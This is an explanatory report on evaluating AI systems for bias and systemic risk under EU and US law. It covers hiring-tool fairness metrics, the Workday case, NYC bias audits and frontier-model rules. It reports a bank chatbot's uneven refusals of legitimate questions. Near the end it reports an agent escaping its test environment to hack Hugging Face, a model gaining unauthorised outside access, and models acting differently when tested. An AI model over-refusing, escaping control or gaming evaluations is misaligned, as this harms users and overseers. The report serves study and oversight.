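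In the following invented example, one group has a larger share of qualified applicants than the other, but the tool has the same predictive value and miss rate for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Qualified applicants | 300 (30%) | 300 (20%) |
| Qualified and selected | 240 | 240 |
| Unqualified and selected | 160 | 160 |
| Predictive value | 240 ÷ 400 = 0.6 | 240 ÷ 400 = 0.6 |
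| Miss rate | 60 ÷ 300 = 0.2 | 60 ÷ 300 = 0.2 |
| False positive rate | 160 ÷ 700 ≈ 23% | 160 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 13% |
| Selection rate | 40% | 27% |

An unqualified applicant from group A is much more likely to get an interview than one from group B. Retraining cannot remove this difference while the predictive values and miss rates stay the same. If the provider lowered group A's false positive rate to 13% without changing its miss rate, the predictive value for group A would rise to about 0.72, and recruiters would have reason to trust recommendations for group B applicants less. Equal selection rates of 40% would require the tool to select 600 people from group B, at most half of whom could be qualified.

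The conflict disappears if both groups contain the same share of qualified people. A tool that never made a mistake would also equalise error rates and predictive values, but it would select 30% of group A and 20% of group B. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so an imperfect tool like COMPAS could not have met both ProPublica's criterion of equal error rates and Northpointe's criterion of equal predictive values.

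The calculation assumes that the figures of 30% and 20% are correct. If the experts who decided which applicants were qualified underrated people from group B, the figures are biased, and a tool that satisfied the metrics would repeat the experts' mistake. Choosing a metric also means choosing between the interests of different people, and that choice cannot be made mathematically. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and considers selection-rate parity well suited to employment. European and American employment law both often start by comparing selection rates, but neither simply requires the rates to be equal.

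### How European law judges a difference

EU employment law forbids direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of their sex, ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation. It also forbids indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it by a legitimate aim pursued through appropriate and necessary means. If the hiring tool ignores applicants' sex but deducts points for career breaks, which more women than men have taken, a lawyer would examine it for indirect discrimination.

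Courts decide whether a disadvantage is "particular" by considering what the harm is, how badly it affects each person and how many people it affects. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, found no fixed threshold for any of these in the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. The Court usually writes that a rule affects "far more" or "considerably more" women than men. In the few judgments with figures, women made up 80% or more of the people the rule disadvantaged. An advocate general, who advises the Court, thought 60% would probably be too little.

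These percentages are not comparable with the fairness metrics that engineers use. In an invented example, 5,000 women and 5,000 men apply through the hiring tool, and employers interview 18% of the women and 24% of the men. A man is then a third more likely than a woman to get an interview, yet women make up only 52% of the rejected applicants.

In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court described a better method, which is to compare the proportions of men and of women who can and cannot meet a requirement. British workers needed two years in a job before they could complain of unfair dismissal, and 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court considered the difference too small to indicate indirect discrimination, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it had persisted for a long time. Even with this method, a lawyer can make the gap look smaller or larger by choosing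 which proportion to emphasise. Women were 11% less likely than men to meet the condition, but 38% more likely to fail it.

The figures must also cover the same people as the disputed rule. The Court once rejected statistics about part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied to all of Germany. An applicant who challenges one employer's use of the hiring tool would therefore probably need figures on that employer's applicants, but the provider may have only combined figures for all its customers.

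A court sometimes needs no statistics to see that a rule disadvantages one group. In *Schnorbus*, a German state gave preference to job applicants who had completed military service. Only men had to serve, so the disadvantage to women was obvious.

Once an applicant has shown enough to suggest a particular disadvantage, the employer must justify the practice, and evaluators can contribute evidence. Finding people who can do the job is a legitimate aim. The tool is an appropriate means only if it finds them, which the hit rate helps to show. To check whether the deduction for career breaks is necessary, the evaluator could remove it and run the test again. If the hit rate fell only from 75% to 74% while women's selection rate rose from 18% to 22% (also invented), the employer would struggle to explain why it needed the deduction.

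### The four-fifths rule

American law has a similar structure. Under Title VII, a plaintiff can show that a particular employment practice has a disparate impact, meaning that it disproportionately harms people of, for example, one race or sex. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer proves this, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an effective, less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The experiment with career breaks would be useful evidence here too.

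American agencies adopted a numerical rule of thumb in 1978. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. If it is below 0.8, or four fifths, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, combine the ratio with a test of whether the gap could easily be due to chance:

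*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

*s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *s* is the selection rate for the two groups combined. If the tool treated the groups alike, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance only about 5% of the time. The table shows three invented results for the hiring tool.

| Selection rates | Applicants in each group | Impact ratio | *z* |
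|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18%, men 24% | 5,000 | 0.75 | 7.4 |
| Women 18%, men 24% | 100 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Women 47%, men 50% | 5,000 | 0.94 | 3.0 |

If 18% of women and 24% of men get interviews, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. With 5,000 people in each group, this gap is almost certainly not due to chance. With 100 in each group, the result is weak evidence, because interviews for two more women would raise the ratio to 0.83, which passes. If the rates are 47% for women and 50% for men, with 5,000 people in each group, the gap passes the rule comfortably but is still unlikely to be due to chance, and 150 more women would have had an interview at the men's rate.

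The ratio and the significance test can disagree in either direction, and neither determines whether the employer broke the law. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 may be lawful if it measures skills the job needs and no alternative would do less harm. A ratio of 0.94 may still support a claim, because smaller differences can count under the 1978 guidelines when they are both statistically and practically significant.

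An engineer could easily raise the ratio by adding points to every woman's score, but Title VII forbids employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs because of race or sex. In the EU, the same adjustment would usually be direct discrimination against men, with narrow exceptions for positive action. The provider should instead find out which features of the tool cause the gap and whether the tool needs them.

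### What pooled figures hide

An impact ratio can also mislead when it covers the wrong set of jobs. Bommasani and colleagues obtained about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used software from pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the company's models recommended or rejected them based on their play. Across all the jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had already published similar totals and found nothing that would prompt an investigation.

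When the researchers examined each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have been recommended. Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without it, they would have found adverse impact in 17.6% of positions.

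In an interview with Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana explains that the total can look balanced even when a model selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. In an invented example, 100 women and 100 men apply for each kind of job. The tool selects 50 women and 30 men for the warehouse, and 20 women and 40 men for finance. It has selected 70 women and 70 men in total, a perfect ratio of 1, although women have only half the men's chance of a job in finance.

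The study is strong evidence against relying on pooled figures, but it doesn't show that pymetrics or its customers broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues could not measure whether recommended applicants were better at the job, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the same purpose. About 60% of applicants had not reported their race. The data also come from one vendor, which assessed applicants with games, so the percentages may not apply to tools that analyse CVs.

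Testing each vacancy separately creates the opposite problem for the hiring tool. If 100 women and 100 men apply for an accounting post and the top 20 contains 7 women and 13 men, the impact ratio is 0.54 but *z* is only 1.4. Ten such vacancies with the same proportions would give a *z* of 4.5. The evaluator should therefore combine vacancies for similar jobs, but test dissimilar jobs, such as accounting and warehouse work, separately.

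### Federal enforcement and the Workday case

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement. The Commission also deleted its guidance on measuring adverse impact in hiring software. But an executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted few or no new federal disparate-impact cases, but more private lawsuits and state agency claims.

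The most prominent private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, a software company, in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and was rejected each time. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours of an application. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate impact claim to proceed.

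Workday sells software and does not hire anyone for its customers, so the court first had to decide whether employment law could apply to it. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated the work of rejecting and advancing applicants. After this ruling, a vendor cannot safely rely on Bana's statement to Dunham that the legal exposure lies with the hiring firm and not the vendor.

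On 6 March 2026 Lin also held that job applicants may bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Workday had cited two federal appeals courts that took the opposite view, according to the trade news site HR Dive (2026), so a higher court may yet disagree.

The parties are now arguing over whether applicants can sue as a group. Lin gave preliminary approval for a collective age claim in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to approve wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's reply of 10 November. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them, since each employer chooses whether to switch the features on. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse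 age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

These are one party's arguments, and Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. But the dispute shows how much a statistical claim depends on ordinary records, because calculating an impact ratio for older applicants requires the applicants' ages and a record of which applicants the software assessed.

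### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 says that an employer using an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

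For a tool that simply accepts or rejects people, the auditor compares selection rates. For a tool that gives scores, such as the invented hiring tool, the city's rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can miss a large difference at the top of the ranking. In the ten accounting vacancies, 500 of the 1,000 women and 500 of the 1,000 men might score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If employers interview only the 200 highest scorers, and these are 70 women and 130 men, the ratio for interviews is 0.54, but the published audit would still show a ratio of 1.

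Pooling data can hide differences here as well. The city lets auditors use data that a vendor has collected from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues read the city's worked example as merging all the positions, and they recommend that auditors calculate the ratio separately for each one.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.4 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although anyone suing under Title VII could use the figure as evidence. The city relies on applicants, journalists and lawyers to react to what employers publish.

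Employers don't reliably publish their audits, because they largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law. If an employer's website shows no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether the employer uses no such software, considers its software exempt or is breaking the law. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that calls this situation "null compliance".

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called its enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to *NYC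 Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers and vendors. The 17 instances were only potential violations, and one company could account for several.

The comptroller's announcement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, attributes much of the problem to employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The department had trouble identifying violations in those cases. It has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

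### Article 10 and data about sensitive characteristics

The AI Act addresses bias by setting requirements for a system's data. From 2 December 2027, Article 10 will require the hiring tool's provider to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must suit the people and places the provider intends the tool for. Applications from New York alone, for example, would be a poor basis for ranking German applicants who have completed an apprenticeship. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, take suitable measures against those biases, and identify gaps in the data.

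Article 10 does not specify which fairness metric to use or how large a difference between groups is allowed. Representative data can still produce an unfair tool, since an accurate sample of past hiring decisions includes the recruiters' prejudices.

EU data protection law limits bias testing more for some characteristics than for others. It gives special protection to information about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things. Sex and age are not in this category, so the provider can usually compare women with men, or older with younger applicants, under the ordinary rules. To test for bias by ethnicity or disability, the provider needs the AI Act's exception for detecting and correcting bias, which the Digital Omnibus extended in 2026 to deployers and to providers of other systems.

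According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the exception applies only if the processing is strictly necessary and the company has first considered whether other data, including synthetic data, would be enough. The company must also replace names with codes where it can, restrict access and onward sharing, and delete the data in time. Orrick points out that the amendment creates no duty to look for bias. A German employer may therefore check the hiring tool for ethnic bias under the new rule but does not have to. The provider still has its own duty under Article 10.

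An evaluator can partly test for disability bias with pairs of synthetic CVs that are identical except that one mentions a wheelchair basketball club. If the scores differ, the tool is reacting to a sign of disability. Real disabled applicants may still do worse even if the scores match, for example because they have more career gaps. Only data on real people can reveal this, and a provider that records this reason for using such data will find it easier to show that processing it was strictly necessary.

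Permission to process sensitive data does not oblige applicants to supply them, and many will not. A provider might be tempted to guess ethnicity from names instead, but wrong guesses make groups look more alike than they are. Take two ethnic groups of equal size with true selection rates of 18% and 24%. If the provider puts a random fifth of each group in the wrong one, the measured rates will be 19.2% and 22.8%. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. (These figures are invented too.)

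### Bias in a bank's chatbot

To test a chatbot for bias, an evaluator has to compare how it treats similar questions from or about different people, because a chatbot doesn't select anyone and so has no selection rates to compare. Buscemi and colleagues did this in their pilot at the Banque Internationale à Luxembourg, whose chatbot, Berry, answers customers' questions about credit cards, loans and other topics.

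The eleven sensitive categories included country of origin, and each category contained particular communities, such as young people or the elderly. The bank's customer service staff drafted their test questions in English, French and German. The researchers had to adapt the testing software to process Berry's conversational answers, and the software then ran thousands of tests.

Berry gave no overtly discriminatory answers, which the researchers attribute to its safety filter. But the same filter caused the uneven refusals of legitimate questions, which the researchers had not designed their test to find. They now recommend testing safety filters separately in any bias evaluation, because a refusal contains no offensive words and would pass a test that checks only for those.

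The published account gives no refusal rates, so it does not show how large the difference was or how often a customer would notice it. Outside employment, the EU's equality directives cover ethnic origin and sex but not age, so an older customer would have to rely on national law. Having to rephrase a question or telephone the bank is a small harm, but Wachter and colleagues conclude from the case law that a minor harm can legally count as a particular disadvantage if it affects many people in a protected group.

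### Whether fairness can be automated

Wachter and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to write EU law's test for discrimination into software. The hiring tool therefore may not be able to check its own rankings and block any that would be discriminatory. Before anyone can calculate a disparity, somebody has to decide which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, which harm counts and which evidence is relevant. European courts make these choices case by case, and legislators deliberately left them room to do so. The developers of a program with a fixed metric and threshold would make these choices in advance for every employer, in effect taking over part of the judge's role.

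Leaving everything to the courts has a serious weakness, as Wachter and colleagues also stress. Judges have often relied on intuition to recognise discrimination, as in the case about military service. But a woman whom the hiring tool ranks 140th out of 200 sees only a rejection letter and cannot know that other women fared badly too. Without an agreed method of measurement, a company can also pick the fairness metric that makes its product look best, and because the metrics conflict, it will often find a favourable one.

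They therefore propose a standard statistic as initial evidence, called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones, within sets of applicants who are comparable in some relevant respect. The invented round with 5,000 women and 5,000 men shows what the condition adds. Women were 52% of the rejected applicants and 43% of those selected for interview, a disparity of nine percentage points. Now suppose they had applied for different jobs:

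| Type of job | Women applying | Men applying | Selection rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office posts | 4,000 | 2,000 | 15% |
| Skilled trades | 1,000 | 3,000 | 30% |

The overall selection rates are still 18% for women and 24% for men, but within each type of job the tool selects women and men equally often. Women make up two thirds of both rejected and successful applicants for office posts, and a quarter of both in the trades, so the conditional disparity is zero. The overall gap arises because women were more likely than men to apply for office posts, which had fewer interviews per applicant.

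Someone still has to choose the condition for the comparison. Comparing people who applied for the same type of job is easy to defend. If the provider compared only applicants with equally long career breaks, the disparity might also disappear, but the deduction for career breaks may be what disadvantages women. A statistician can calculate both comparisons, but a court has to decide which is fair. Wachter and colleagues therefore want a consistent procedure for measuring disparities but not a fixed legal interpretation of the results.

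Their answer to the problem is convincing but incomplete. With a standard calculation, the provider would know where to look for bias, a rejected applicant would have something to take to court, and a flattering choice of metric would be easier to spot. But the two sides could still end up in what one advocate general called a "battle of numbers", which favours the party with the better statisticians. The provider of a hiring tool also starts with an advantage because it holds the data.

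Requiring statistical evidence of discrimination could also leave the smallest groups worse off. A provider may have only a handful of applicants who are known to be blind, too few to compare selection rates meaningfully. If the provider added a timed visual puzzle to the application, a court should be able to see that it disadvantages blind applicants without such a comparison.

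## Evaluating the most capable general-purpose models

Suppose the hypothetical hiring tool runs on a large general-purpose model that its provider rents from another company. Other customers use the same model to write software, translate contracts or answer chemistry questions. The AI Act regulates the hiring tool by its intended purpose, but it cannot regulate the model that way because the model's developer could not have listed all these uses before release. The Act instead requires developers of the most capable models to find out what harm their models could do, whoever uses them.

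Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, such as being able to break into a computer network, and dangerous propensities, such as tending to hide mistakes. Unlike a high hit rate for a hiring tool, a high score on a hacking test is a warning. A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to get the model to succeed at hacking.

### The steps from Article 55 to a release decision

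Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act identifies mainly by how much computation was used to train them. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The article does not specify particular tests or an acceptable level of risk.

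The details are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies may rely on the Code to show that they comply, though signing it does not create a presumption of conformity. Those that don't rely on it must show that their own methods are adequate. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with systemic risk.

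Under that chapter, a provider first writes a framework describing how it manages risk, and then applies the framework to each model. The provider starts by identifying risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks that the particular model might create, and write scenarios of how each harm could happen.

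In the next step, evaluation, the Code allows many methods, from exam questions to uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Evaluators must bring out the model's full ability, for example by giving it the tools and time a determined attacker would have.

The provider then compares the results with risk tiers that it has set in advance. It must define the tiers in measurable terms, usually by capability, but the Code leaves it to choose where they lie. In an invented example, a model reaches a tier if it raises the share of untrained people who complete a harmless substitute for a weapons task by 20 percentage points. In the uplift study, 14 of 40 people succeed with the model and 8 of 40 without it:

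uplift = 35% − 20% = 15 percentage points

standard error = √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 40 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 40) ≈ 9.8 percentage points

95% confidence interval ≈ −4 to 34 percentage points

The estimated uplift of 15 points is below the tier, but the study's results are consistent with both no uplift and an uplift well above the tier. If the estimate stayed at 15 points, the provider would need about 600 people in each group to rule out an uplift of 20 points.

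After the comparison, the provider decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for weak evidence and for safeguards that might fail. The invented study would therefore be a poor basis for release, even though its main result is on the acceptable side of the threshold. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must add safeguards or hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, and then assess it again.

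Providers send the AI Office a report on each model, normally before release. The report must explain why the provider considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. The Code exempts models that are at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, and providers that searched early but found no qualified evaluator. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exemption could matter a great deal.

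### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists the Office's powers by article. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model and obtain access to it, either when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can require changes under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

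The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish website TIC's en la Web, reports more than 30 recipients and describes two lines of inquiry, one into the safety of the most advanced models and one into copyright and transparency.

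Two incidents in the summer made the safety questions more urgent. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. If the formal answers are also insufficient, Article 92 would allow the Office to test the models itself.

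Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because Article 55 applies to providers that put models on the EU market, and a model that escapes during testing may not be on the market yet. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development, but it is voluntary. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

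Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission appears not to have done so, or to have fined a model provider, by early December.

### Company frameworks under California and New York law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also regulate the most capable models, but they depend much more on what each company promises. Both focus on catastrophic risk, which California defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

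| | EU (Article 55 and the Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | As in California |
| What they publish | Summaries, where needed to manage the risks | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | As in California |
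| Public body that receives information | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes its risk thresholds, tests, safeguards and use of outside evaluators, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds. The developer must follow the framework and make no materially false or misleading statement about doing so. Its report on each new model must summarise the risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part.

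The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further and would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor agreed to sign it only with amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's.

State law therefore raises the separate questions of whether a company followed its published framework and whether that framework keeps risk low. A legal reviewer can answer the first by comparing the framework with the company's records, but the second is a technical question. A company could follow its framework perfectly even if the thresholds were so high that a dangerous model would pass. Another could break the law by failing to run a promised test on a harmless model.

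The second kind of divergence could easily arise in practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger of AI systems taking over much of AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If a legally binding framework required extra safeguards at such a threshold, a company that failed to notice the crossing would be in breach even though the risk was low.

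A company may also be mistaken about its own safeguards. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure in August that its filters against help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months, affecting 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had published in February. Anyone who had checked its compliance using only the February report would have missed the problem.

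Making a company's promises enforceable also gives it a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who criticizes Anthropic for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its voluntary safety policy. Calvin says the compliance framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

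Amodei has a point, since a company would publish fewer goals if it could be fined for missing any of them. But if the stricter commitments are only in the voluntary policy, a California court may have little to enforce when the company abandons them. SB 53 also lets companies change their frameworks if they publish the new version with their reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, for example, records updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

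European law is less exposed to this problem because Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks, whatever they commit to in their frameworks. The AI Office could therefore object to a framework even if the provider had followed it exactly. To make a convincing objection, it would need technical evidence that the risk was too high.

### How well common benchmarks cover the Code's risks

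Public benchmarks are the easiest source of such evidence to obtain. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the Code these benchmarks cover. They read the documentation of five large AI developers, found 23 commonly used benchmarks and selected five that seemed relevant to safety. They then added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions, for a total of 194,955 questions.

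A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled every question by which of the Code's 13 capabilities and 9 propensities it tested. The researchers checked these labels against those that experts had assigned by hand to 597 of the questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

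On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. A question can count in more than one category. The whole collection had 31 questions on offensive hacking, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5 on autonomy. No question in the collection tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

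The researchers also grouped the categories under the Code's four compulsory risks:

| Risk | Questions counted | Largest category among them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | Making things up: 104,640 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | Tendency to use capabilities harmfully: 1,857 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | Encouraging illegal acts: 1,353 |
| Loss of control | 844 | Conflict with human intentions or values: 813 |

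These totals overstate the coverage. Only 642 questions directly concern manipulation, persuasion or deception. Most of the 813 questions under loss of control come from philosophy exams and test whether a model knows ethical theories, so a model could get full marks on them and still disobey its operators.

The study also has weaknesses that make coverage look worse. The researchers left out coding benchmarks, although writing code is an important part of hacking. They also left out a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, even though their own survey listed it as one that both OpenAI and Anthropic used. The figure of 17 weapons questions therefore results partly from their selection and doesn't show that developers failed to test for this risk. The researchers knew that companies also commission confidential evaluations, but wanted to measure the evidence that companies make public.

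The check against human experts is weaker for rare categories. If 17 of 194,955 questions concern such weapons, a random sample of 597 would contain 0.05 of them on average. The high kappa values are therefore almost no evidence of how well Gemini recognises these questions. Some totals differ slightly between the study's tables. MMLU, the largest benchmark, has only about 14,000 test questions, so the study's count of 115,700 apparently includes practice questions distributed with it.

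The main finding probably still holds. General knowledge exams cannot show whether a model would evade oversight, however accurately someone labels them. A provider that sent the AI Office only scores from such exams would have little evidence about three of the four compulsory risks.

Evaluators have since developed tests for some of the empty categories. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covers "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company operate outside its control. To assess Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used two tests of research ability. In one, an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. The other is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

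These tests match the Code's risks more closely than multiple-choice exams do, but they may not stay useful for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Once models complete nearly every task in a test, the test no longer shows how much they have improved. A provider's framework can therefore define a risk tier in measurable terms even though evaluators no longer have a test that can measure it.

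### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is harder to test for than knowledge or skill. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic argues in eight steps that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. It first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm unnoticed. It also claims that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped detection, and that safeguards would probably stop some kinds of harm. If pervasive misalignment did go undetected, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

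Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

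These conclusions are compatible. This kind of catastrophe requires a model to have harmful aims, be able to pursue them and get past the safeguards. If there were a 1% chance (an invented figure) that a model was capable enough, the risk could not exceed 1%, even if the model were certainly misaligned and had no safeguards. A reviewer who trusts the evidence on capabilities can therefore accept the overall conclusion while rejecting much of the argument.

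Safety that depends on models having limited abilities lasts only as long as those limits do. Evidence that a model lacks an ability no longer applies once a successor acquires that ability, though evidence that the model has good aims might still be useful. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, as Anthropic acknowledges.

METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier review of Anthropic's February report on automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

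METR's task was to assess risk, and it did not judge whether Anthropic had complied with any law. The table shows what its October findings might mean if a company had relied on the same evidence to meet its legal duties.

| METR's finding | Under the EU Code | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was probably low | Supports accepting the risk, if the safety margin is wide enough | Does not settle whether the company followed its framework |
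| The main reason was limited capability | The provider should name this as a condition that may cease to hold | Matters if the framework promises a new assessment when capabilities grow |
| The evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment | The provider may have failed to justify its decision | Matters if the company publicly overstated its evidence |
| The methods might have missed a higher risk | Calls for a wider margin or better tests | Matters if the framework promised tests able to detect it |

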